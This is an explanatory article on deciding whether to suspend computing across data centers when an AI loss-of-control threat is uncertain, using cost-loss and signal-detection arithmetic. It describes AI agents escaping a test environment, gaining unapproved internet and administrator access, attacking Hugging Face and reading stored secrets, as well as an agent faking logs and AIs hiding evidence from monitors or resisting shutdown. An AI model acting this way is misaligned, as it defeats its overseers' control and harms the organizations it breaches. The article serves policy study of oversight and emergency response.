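# Deciding whether to suspend computing on a mass scale when an AI threat is uncertain

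## What a mass compute suspension is and what decision it poses

A mass compute suspension is a temporary halt to computing across many data centers or cloud regions at once, including computers used by people unconnected with the threat. A government or a group of companies would order one if an AI system might be running outside anyone's control and nobody knew exactly which machines it was on. No mass suspension has ever taken place. The decision is whether to stop the computers of hospitals, banks and shops in response to a warning that might be wrong.

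### Compute and shared infrastructure

Compute is the hardware that trains and runs AI systems: chips, the servers that hold them and the data centers that house the servers. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, with its own cooling and backup power. Most organizations don't own one and instead rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, whose software splits each server into several "virtual machines" and assigns them to different customers. Renting is cheap partly because customers are busy at different hours and split the cost of engineers, guards and electricity. A hospital's appointment system and a shop's checkout may therefore run in the same building, or on the same server, without either customer knowing.

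Data centers, cloud services and networks that serve many unrelated customers are shared infrastructure. In November 2026, for example, a single Microsoft failure hit police departments, schools and governments along with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Providers group their data centers into regions, and the loss of a whole region is rarer and worse. Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 effectively took the AWS region in Bahrain offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that six months later AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one damaged zone in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes wrecked equipment, which an orderly suspension would not do, so this is an extreme case of losing a region.

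A data center operator who knows which virtual machines an AI system is using can switch those off and leave the rest running. If the operator does not know, stopping the AI may mean stopping other customers' computing too, including a hospital's. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased data center space as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's genuine billing account, so no complete list of its access exists, and it gives the firm false logs. If an agent like that had spread to sites in several regions,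 the operators could not confidently tell its machines from everyone else's, so the sure way to stop it at those sites would be to shut down everything there.

Some very large AI data centers serve a single developer, so closing one would disrupt few other users. But running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that an escaped system could run in many more places than it could have been trained, most of them smaller and harder to spot. Rented cloud servers are one obvious option.

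### Four things people call a shutdown

Politicians and journalists use "shutdown" and "kill switch" for several different acts, which harm very different groups of people. Members of the US Congress introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their own products (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*), which is very different from closing a cloud region.

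Withdrawing one model is the narrowest act. The developer stops serving it, and other computing continues. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using them, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. A withdrawal does not stop copies already running on machines the developer does not control.

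A company can also pause its training, which delays new models but leaves existing ones in use. The company bears most of the cost. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause. These two episodes are the closest that 2026 came to a mass suspension, but neither came very close, since both left shared infrastructure running.

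Closing selected data centers or cloud regions is different because it stops the work of everyone with machines there, whatever they were doing. A data center's operator can close it voluntarily. If the operator is unwilling or cannot be reached, a court could order the closure, but Colgan and colleagues warn that this would take time. A mass compute suspension consists of many such closures at once.

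Finally, an authority can carry out a mass suspension by cutting networks or power, though both methods are crude. To isolate a site from the internet, officials would have to reach many private parties, and a single missed connection could leave the AI a way out. Cutting grid power may not stop the computers. In a white paper, Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. A cut over a wide area could therefore leave nearby homes without power while the servers kept running. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped system as quickly as the situation would demand.

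The breadth of an action matters more than the equipment it acts on. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from the research center CSET (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), points out that the same kind of intervention can disconnect one chip or an entire data center, and that broader actions tend to cause more collateral damage. Scale also affects feasibility. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and that a global one is almost impossible.

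Closing data centers also has limits. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard shutting down an AI as fairly straightforward while it remains inside data centers, but they think it unclear whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely across personal computers. A mass suspension is therefore useful only after the AI has spread beyond any single site that its owner could close and before it has settled on hardware that no closure would affect. Even then, Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

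### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control is the threat that would justify a suspension. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent slips out of a test environment and its developer switches it off an hour later, that is not loss of control under this definition, because the developer regained control easily.

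Other definitions are looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), written for RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, counts any situation as loss of control if human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and it includes cases where people hand over control passively. The same warning can therefore be correct under one definition and mistaken under another, and an authority that has not chosen between them will have trouble specifying what it is looking for.

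Experts also disagree about whether humans will lose control of AI, so whoever receives the first serious warning will have no consensus to rely on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider loss of control implausible, while others believe it could end in human extinction. The report, which predates the break-in at Hugging Face, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still found the scenarios only weakly plausible, but it treated that as a reason to keep monitoring.

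Incidents also differ in how much it would take to stop them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts them into three classes by the restrictions on critical infrastructure they warrant.

Class 0 incidents warrant restricting at most a single facility. Gruetzemacher's example is an agent in one data center that writes and distributes malware that exploits many previously unknown software flaws. The damage may be serious, but the developer detects the agent and shuts it down without outside help.

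Class 1 incidents warrant restrictions such as shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions, or disrupting the networks that connect them. Mass compute suspension is a Class 1 response. An example of a Class 1 incident would be an agent that had copied itself to rented servers in several regions.

Class 2 incidents warrant a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity. Gruetzemacher would reserve this for something like the imminent disempowerment of humanity, since the shutdown itself would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

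The boundaries between the classes are unclear, as Gruetzemacher concedes, but the step from Class 0 to Class 1 is probably abrupt. An incident that closing one building cannot end is likely to involve either many AI agents acting together or one system running in many copies. In either case, there is little reason to expect that closing two or three buildings would be enough. An official would then have to choose between closing one site and closing a great many, with few options in between, just when the AI's location was least certain.

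This argument rests on reasoning about how such systems would spread, since there are no past cases to check it against. Gruetzemacher's own paper describes a partial exception. For a short time after it escapes, a system has no backup copies and still depends on machines that people can identify. A small closure might be enough then, but people would have to act fast, which usually means acting with less evidence.

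### The decision and its four outcomes

An authority that has received a warning can suspend computing or let it continue, and the threat may or may not be serious enough to justify a suspension, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The threat justifies a suspension | No threat justifies a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority suspends** | Justified suspension: patients, customers and businesses at the closed sites suffer, but less than they and others would have suffered from the AI | False alarm: the same people suffer and nobody gains |
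| **Computing continues** | Missed threat: potentially everyone suffers, including people who never used the AI or the cloud | Correct restraint: the decision harms nobody |

A suspension can be a false alarm even if the warning was partly true. Suppose an agent has escaped, but its developer could have stopped it by closing one cluster. This is a Class 0 incident, and suspending computing across three regions would be a false alarm because the threat did not justify it. The table also applies only if suspending works. If the AI has already moved to machines outside the closed sites, the public suffers the harms of both the suspension and the threat.

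Officials will hear much more from people harmed by a false alarm than from people a missed threat would harm, whichever risk is greater. A clinic that cancelled operations or a shop that lost a weekend's sales during a needless suspension can come forward, knowing who harmed it and roughly how much. Until a missed threat does its damage, the people it will hurt do not know they have a stake in the decision, so they have no reason to lobby for a suspension.

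Officials who order a mass compute suspension may not find out afterwards whether it was needed, and may never be able to show that it was. Whether the suspension worked or the alarm was false, the hospitals have been offline and no AI catastrophe has happened. Investigators might find decisive traces on the closed servers, and in some cases surely would. But an abrupt power cut erases whatever a machine held only in working memory, and logs that a capable system has falsified prove little. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI which survived in a contained state would probably not make itself known, and that the quiet would tempt people to switch everything back on. If they did so before removing the threat, they would face it again. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

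They have no agreed rule for when to give it. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to give the order. Hall notes that they might have to decide before they have all the information.

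There are three broad views on how to make that decision. The first favors suspending early, on incomplete evidence, because an AI given more time may spread beyond the reach of any shutdown. The second favors holding back, because a suspension would certainly harm hospitals and businesses while the threat remains uncertain. Its supporters can cite *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), which objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would give the order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The third is that an authority should start with the narrowest halt that might work, widen it only as the evidence grows, and make every step easy to undo. This approach relies in part on circuit breakers, which are halts agreed in advance that start automatically at a set trigger.

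## Calculating when to act and when to wait

Supporters of all three views weigh the same two harms, a needless suspension and a missed threat. Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic for choices like this long ago. It shows which inputs matter most and how much an error in each would change the answer, but it cannot settle when to order a mass compute suspension because nobody has good values for the inputs.

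### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters call the calculation the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on the usefulness of weather forecasts, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and mentions ice on a road as a typical case. A road authority can spread salt at a cost *C*, or do nothing and lose *L* if ice forms. It should salt the road when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the probability of ice. Thompson and Brier derived this rule in 1955, and Thompson (1972) gives it in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*. If salting costs $1,000 and ice would cause a loss of $20,000, the authority should salt the road whenever the chance of ice is above 5%.

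Protection is rarely complete. Thompson's survey of American farms and businesses put their yearly weather losses at about $12.7 billion, of which adequate warnings could have averted only $5.3 billion. A suspension would be incomplete too, so the rule needs another quantity, *e*, for the share of the loss that a suspension would avert. The four possible outcomes then have these costs:

| | Real threat | No threat |
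|---|---|---|
| **Suspend** | *C* + (1 − *e*) × *L* | *C* |
| **Continue** | *L* | 0 |

If computing continues, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If the authority suspends, it incurs *C* for certain, plus *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* for the harm that gets through anyway. Suspending is cheaper when *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

*C* has to cover everything a suspension costs, including weaker compliance next time if false alarms have that effect.

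People easily forget *e* because they tend to assume that switching something off stops it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), stopping it requires people to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. If several systems are involved, or people have already acted on the AI's output, switching off the original system may help without stopping the wider process. Halving *e* doubles how probable the threat must be before an authority should act.

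Even an excellent detector therefore doesn't justify a suspension that would achieve little. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) calculates this effect for monitors that stop a failing AI agent and restart it. With the same alarm quality in each case, restarting lowers the overall success rate by five percentage points if restarted agents never succeed, leaves it unchanged if they succeed 10% of the time, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

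### From an alarm to a probability

*p* is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose monitors at cloud providers examine suspicious activity, and one case in 10,000 is a real threat that would justify a suspension. This is the base rate, the frequency of real threats before anyone considers a particular warning. Their detector catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases.

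Out of a million cases, 100 are real threats, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it flags 9,999 of those. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.94%. The false alarm ratio, the share of all warnings that turn out to be false, is 99%, even though the detector misclassifies only 1% of harmless cases. This happens because harmless cases are so common that 1% of them is about 100 times the number of real threats.

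The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a real threat are 1 to 9,999. The alarm is 95 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not (95% ÷ 1%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 95 to 9,999, which is again a probability of about 0.94%.

Suppose a suspension costs $50 billion and works perfectly, so that *e* = 1. The $50 billion is illustrative, since the actual cost would depend on how many regions closed and for how long. Under these assumptions, acting on the alarm is worthwhile only if *L* exceeds $50 billion ÷ 0.0094, or about $5.3 trillion. An authority that suspended computing at every alarm would do so about 106 times for each real threat it caught, at a total cost of about $5.3 trillion.

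If a second signal arrives, independent of the first and with a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise from 95:9,999 to 1,900:9,999, a probability of about 16%. The loss that would justify acting falls by a factor of 17, to $50 billion ÷ 0.16, or about $313 billion, even though the second signal is much weaker than the first. The authority would suspend computing about six times per real threat instead of 106.

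### How strong the evidence has to be

An authority could also decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before it suspends computing. This method comes from signal detection theory. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considers an observer who must decide whether a varying voltage is only noise or contains a signal. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the 1954 paper's formula for the best threshold and applies the theory to medicine and aircraft inspection. The threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if there is a threat than if there is none. It equals the odds against a threat before any evidence comes in, multiplied by a second fraction, which is how much worse a false alarm is than correct restraint, divided by how much better a justified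 suspension is than a missed threat.

In the cost table above, a false alarm costs *C* and a justified suspension saves *e* × *L* − *C*. Suppose *L* is $10 trillion and a suspension would avert 90% of it. The formula then gives a threshold of 9,999 × 50 ÷ (9,000 − 50), with the money in billions, or about 56. The first alarm, at 95, exceeds this threshold, but the second signal, at 20, would not if it came alone.

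The formula also sets a maximum false-alarm rate for a usable detector. *RESCUE* (2026), a robotics paper, calculates the break-even rate for stopping a robot partway through a task as the expected loss avoided by halting failed attempts early, divided by the extra loss from halting a good one. In the suspension example, a detector that catches 95% of threats breaks even if it wrongly flags about 1.7% of harmless cases. The invented detector's rate of 1% is below that limit. If the rate were 2%, an authority would do better to ignore a lone alarm.

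Changing the threshold for action can't reduce both missed threats and false alarms. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If radiologists act when the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. Only better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, and it usually takes time to gather.

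### What waiting costs

Two 1945 papers by the statistician Abraham Wald, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* and *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, address when to stop collecting evidence and decide. In Wald's test, an investigator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive. The investigator treats the threat as real if the product rises above an upper limit, treats the case as harmless if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

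The limits depend on which error rates the investigator will accept. For a 1% chance of flagging a harmless case and a 5% chance of missing a real one, the upper limit is about 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. The first alarm in the example reaches that limit by itself, but 99% of such alarms are false. An official who chose 1% and 5% because they seemed strict would be ignoring the base rate and the harm each kind of error would do.

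Wald's test also minimizes the number of observations, which is not quite what an authority needs. Unlike a batch of factory parts under inspection, an escaped AI may spread while the authority gathers evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar problem in an economic model of slowing AI development. A pause stops the danger from building stronger models, but the danger from models already in use continues to accumulate.

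The same calculation can account for the losses caused by waiting. This example keeps *L* at $10 trillion and *C* at $50 billion, and assumes that a suspension starting now would avert 90% of the loss. One alarm has sounded, so *p* is 0.94%. The second signal, if it comes, will arrive after a delay. It appears in 80% of real cases and 4% of false ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 20.

1. **Suspend now.** The expected loss averted is 0.94% × 0.9 × $10 trillion, or $84.7 billion. After subtracting the $50 billion cost, the net benefit is $34.7 billion.
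2. **Wait, and suspend only if the second signal appears.** The chance that the threat is real and the signal appears is 0.94% × 80%, or 0.75%. The chance that the threat is false and the signal appears anyway is 99.06% × 4%, or 3.96%. The authority therefore suspends 4.7% of the time, at an expected cost of $2.4 billion.
3. **Value the later suspension.** Call the share of the loss that it would still avert *w*. The expected loss averted is 0.75% × *w* × $10 trillion, or $75.3 billion × *w*.
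4. **Compare.** Waiting is better if 75.3 × *w* − 2.4 is greater than 34.7, which means that *w* must be at least about 49%.

The second step assumes that the authority does nothing if the signal does not appear. That is the right choice here, because the signal's absence lowers *p* to 0.2%. Suspending then would avert an expected loss of at most $17.8 billion, well below the cost.

Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if it makes the suspension almost half as effective. It avoids a suspension about 95% of the time, but it misses the one in five real threats that never produce a second signal and catches the others late.

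This result is sensitive to the size of the loss:

| Loss if the threat is real and nobody acts | Share a later suspension must still avert for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| $6 trillion | 7% |
| $10 trillion | 49% |
| $15 trillion | 70% |
| $20 trillion | 81% |
| $28 trillion | 90% |

If *L* is above roughly $28 trillion, the authority has no reason to wait, because it would suspend whether or not the second signal appeared. If *L* is $6 trillion, the benefit of suspending now barely exceeds its cost, and waiting is better even if the delay removes most of the suspension's effect. Two officials who disagreed only about *L* could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an error in calculation.

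The 49% also implies a deadline. Suppose the AI has a fixed chance each hour of moving beyond the reach of any suspension. If that chance is 2%, the share that a suspension would avert falls from 90% to 49% in about 30 hours. At 5% it takes about 12 hours, and at 10% about six. Evidence on how fast real threats would grow is needed to judge whether the second signal would arrive before the deadline.

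### Why irreversibility can favor either choice

Each side in this dispute says the other would do something irreversible. Economists have studied that argument since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, examined decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Building now destroys the wilderness whatever anyone learns later, while waiting keeps both choices open. A calculation that uses only today's average expectations omits the value of keeping both choices open, so it favors building too often. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally involve some restriction on development.

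This value, now called option value, is the difference between what people can expect if they choose after learning more and what they can expect if they choose today. In the suspension example, if delay did not weaken the suspension at all, waiting for the second signal would be worth $65.4 billion and acting now $34.7 billion, so the option value would be $30.7 billion. According to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. An official gains nothing by waiting if there is no prospect of new evidence, or if the evidence arrives after the AI has spread too far.

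Either continuing or suspending could be the irreversible choice, like building on the land. Continuing is irreversible if the AI may soon be beyond reach, because officials can restart suspended computers later but can't retrieve the AI. Suspending is also irreversible if patients would die while hospital systems were down, or if firms would fail. Sunstein warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem, and a mass suspension looks like a clear example.

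The economist Robert Pindyck has shown that unrecoverable costs favor waiting, while lasting damage favors acting now. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), he compares adopting a pollution policy now with waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. The policy costs $2 billion, which nobody can recover. By a conventional calculation, adopting it now yields a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting is better by $0.087 billion because the pollution may prove less harmful than people feared. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant disappears, making the damage last longer, acting at once is better by $0.162 billion.

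Greater uncertainty about the threat can also favor waiting over acting early. When Pindyck widened the range of possible harm but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting in the original case rose from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. It rose because people who wait avoid regretting the policy if the news turns out to be good. The worse bad outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because the policy would be in force under either plan once the bad news had arrived.

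That last result depends on the policy in Pindyck's example still being available and effective after ten years. A suspension of computing might not be. If the bad outcome is an AI that nobody can reach any more, officials who wait for evidence of it would learn too late to act, and a wider range of possible harm could favor acting early. Irreversibility therefore does not by itself support either acting or waiting. The choice depends on how much of each harm would be permanent and how quickly officials would learn which one they faced.

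### Where the calculation breaks down

The example gave *p* to two significant figures, but a real authority could not be that precise. Thompson's *p* was how often bad weather followed forecasts of a given kind, and Thompson had more than 50,000 forecasts to check. There are no confirmed cases of the threat a mass suspension would be meant to counter, so the base rate is a guess. It also isn't well defined until an authority chooses among the competing definitions of loss of control. The detector's 95% is a guess too, because its developers could measure it only on simulated threats.

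Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply signal detection theory to the philosophy of science and conclude that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without base-rate information. The guess at the base rate matters a great deal. In the first version of the example, where a suspension works perfectly, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 means that acting on a single alarm pays if the loss exceeds $576 billion. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to almost $53 trillion.

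An authority that lacks a precise base rate can still calculate how high the rate would have to be to justify a suspension. If the potential loss is $10 trillion and a suspension would avert 90% of it, acting on a single alarm is worthwhile when the base rate is above about 1 in 17,000. Officials then have to judge only whether the actual rate is above or below that threshold. Gan takes a similar approach to an unknown quantity, asking whether a policy's guarantees would hold at every value that a regulator cannot rule out. But if the plausible base rates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and officials cannot settle the choice by this calculation.

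The cost-loss rule minimizes total costs over a long run of decisions. Thompson pointed out that this assumes a user with unlimited capital, and that most real users cannot survive a string of bad results. Such users might protect against rain in Seattle at a reported chance of 25%, although the long-run rule sets the threshold at 40%. A society that could not recover from a missed threat has a similar reason to act at a lower probability. But if the authority acts on single alarms, the long-run rule already implies about 106 suspensions for each real threat, and few economies could absorb that many.

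The loss itself may have no agreed upper limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) analyzes disasters whose probabilities are tiny and "not objectively knowable". If people are averse to risk and the probability of a loss shrinks too slowly as the loss gets larger, the expected harm has no finite value. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to impose a limit, similar to the value that economists put on a human life but applied to civilization or the natural world. The results depended heavily on where that limit was set.

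A simpler case shows the same effect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a real threat would cost $10 trillion and a 1% chance that it would cost $10,000 trillion. The average is about $110 trillion, and over 90% of it comes from the outcome that people know least about. Without that outcome, a suspension is worthwhile once the probability of a real threat reaches 0.56%. Including it lowers the threshold to 0.05%. If the possible loss had no limit, even the faintest suspicion would justify shutting everything down. But an opponent could argue that a mass suspension might itself cause an unlimited loss, and the rule would then require comparing two unlimited losses.

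Averages can mislead even when every loss is finite. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that where damage is slight up to some unknown tipping point and severe beyond it, the damage at the average level of pollution can be very different from the average damage. Harm from an escaped AI may follow the same pattern, so officials who estimate its most likely spread and calculate only the harm from that spread could badly understate *L*.

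*p* rises from 0.94% to 16% only if the second signal is independent of the first. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice distorts the final probability. Two companies may each report a rogue agent because both rely on the same monitoring software, or because one heard about it from the other. If later reports only repeat the first, *p* stays at 0.94% however many companies make them. Partial overlap has nearly the same effect. Suppose the cause of the first false alarm often triggers the second too, so that the second signal appears in 40% of the harmless cases already flagged instead of 4%. Its likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 2, *p* rises only to 1.9%, and the loss needed to justify a suspension is $2.7 trillion instead of $313 billion.

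An escaped AI, unlike the weather, might try to fool forecasters. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that a system pursuing a goal generally has an incentive to avoid shutdown, because shutdown ends its chances of achieving anything further. The agent in the hypothetical case from Brown University gave its owner false logs. If an AI could hide the second signal so that it appeared in 20% of real cases instead of 80%, officials would learn very little from its absence. The probability of a threat would fall only from 0.94% to 0.79%, which is still high enough to justify a suspension in the example, so waiting would be pointless even if the AI were not spreading at all.

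The possibility that an AI is concealing its activity strengthens the case for acting early, but the possibility of forged evidence weakens it. Someone who wanted hospitals and banks offline could plant evidence of a rogue AI so that the authorities would shut them down. Once officials know that forgery is easy, any signal a forger could produce has a lower likelihood ratio, so even real warnings carry less weight. Publishing the threshold for action makes both concealment and forgery easier, because an AI can work out how much activity it can risk and a forger can work out how much evidence to plant.

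## The case for suspending early on incomplete evidence

People who favor early suspension think switching off computers may no longer work by the time the evidence is complete. The fullest arguments for not waiting come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's researchers write mostly about stopping development for years and much less about closing cloud regions in an emergency, but most of their reasons apply to both.

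### What people could recover from

A mass compute suspension would be expensive, but people could switch the computers back on afterward, and the economy could make up a week's lost output over time. Nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. Gruetzemacher notes that such a loss would not always end in extinction, but that humanity would be stuck indefinitely with whatever followed. An authority that mistakenly waits may therefore have no chance to do better next time, as it could after a mistaken suspension.

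This is true of societies but not of every person in them, since patients could die while hospital systems were down. A fairer version of the argument is that a suspension permanently harms some people, while a permanent loss of control would harm nearly everyone and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. That is a good reason to give loss of control much more weight, but only if the threat could become permanent. An escaped agent that steals data and then has no more rented servers to run on could not become a permanent threat.

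According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on avoiding extinction, current AI development will probably end in catastrophe. MIRI recommends building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects, before governments agree on whether to use it. A disaster that governments recognized as a warning could then lead to a short pause to contain the immediate danger. But MIRI sees no guarantee that a warning would come before a calamity, so it suggests that governments might use the switch sooner.

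In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI explain why a clear warning might never come. AI systems have already tried to escape, but only some of the time and in contrived laboratory tests, so people dismissed it. They argue that a slightly more competent attempt next year won't be news, and that the attempt that succeeds will come too late to serve as a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion after examining pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure. To change policy, an event would have to come early enough, shock people, and turn them against AI development rather than toward buying more AI for defense. However, the essay leaves escaped autonomous systems, the most likely reason for a mass suspension,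 to future work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, because it would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last second. If they are right, an emergency shutdown can only work against a weaker AI. Suspending early makes sense if there is a stage at which an AI could become unstoppable but has not yet.

### The period when an escaped system is still vulnerable

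Gruetzemacher calls such a stage the self-exfiltration window. It is one of four situations in which an AI deliberately resists human control. The situations differ in how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure.

| | Not yet embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | Self-exfiltration window: the system has just begun operating independently, but has no backup copies and needs computers that people can identify | Rogue AI: the system has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
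| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue: the system resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | Swarm: many modest agents copy themselves across cloud servers and personal devices |

Early suspension is most valuable in the self-exfiltration window, but officials might have trouble recognizing it. A nuisance rogue and a much more capable system could look alike at first, since each would be an AI on a few machines resisting shutdown. Investigators could tell them apart by watching what the AI did next, but a capable one might use that time to spread. Supporters of early suspension would treat every such case as dangerous and accept that most would turn out to be nuisances.

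To use the window, people would need to know which machines to shut down. Barnett and colleagues, who work at MIRI, suggest tracing a rogue AI through its internet addresses and slowing its spread with identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and freelancing websites. They rate tracking AI chip shipments and inspecting data centers as technically ready. Chips that securely report their location still lack working prototypes. An authority that acted today could therefore locate many AI chips without learning which ones the AI was using, so an early suspension would have to be broad.

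The window for an effective suspension may also shrink. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that dangerous systems may come to need fewer chips as algorithms improve, so an escaped AI could run in more places. They want even governments that are not yet convinced of the danger to start tracking chips now.

Gruetzemacher's support for acting early is qualified. Under the framework, the response to a hostile AI escalates in stages, each authorized by more senior officials than the last, and the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real. But Gruetzemacher concedes that people may not be able to reach such confidence quickly, and that some incidents could develop faster than humans make decisions. Events in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence about how often that would happen.

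### How quickly people reacted in July 2026

The best-documented case is the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment and their break-in at Hugging Face. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how it detected the agents and responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. The three investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, with Greenblatt on contract from the safety group Redwood Research. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for when it noticed and acted.

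| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Posted a first message on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's research systems | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not approved | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and the internet |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
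| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| July 11 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 12 | Many agents stopped at about 01:30, including the main coordinators, for unknown reasons | |
| July 13 | Took their last actions against Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
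| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert sounded at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and told the company |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, and a committee that met on Monday morning would have been too late to stop nearly all of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that, among the agents using the main message board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent's early success on July 11.

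OpenAI's response on July 19 was much quicker, but five and a half hours still passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. The delay could therefore have left OpenAI less able to see what the agents were doing.

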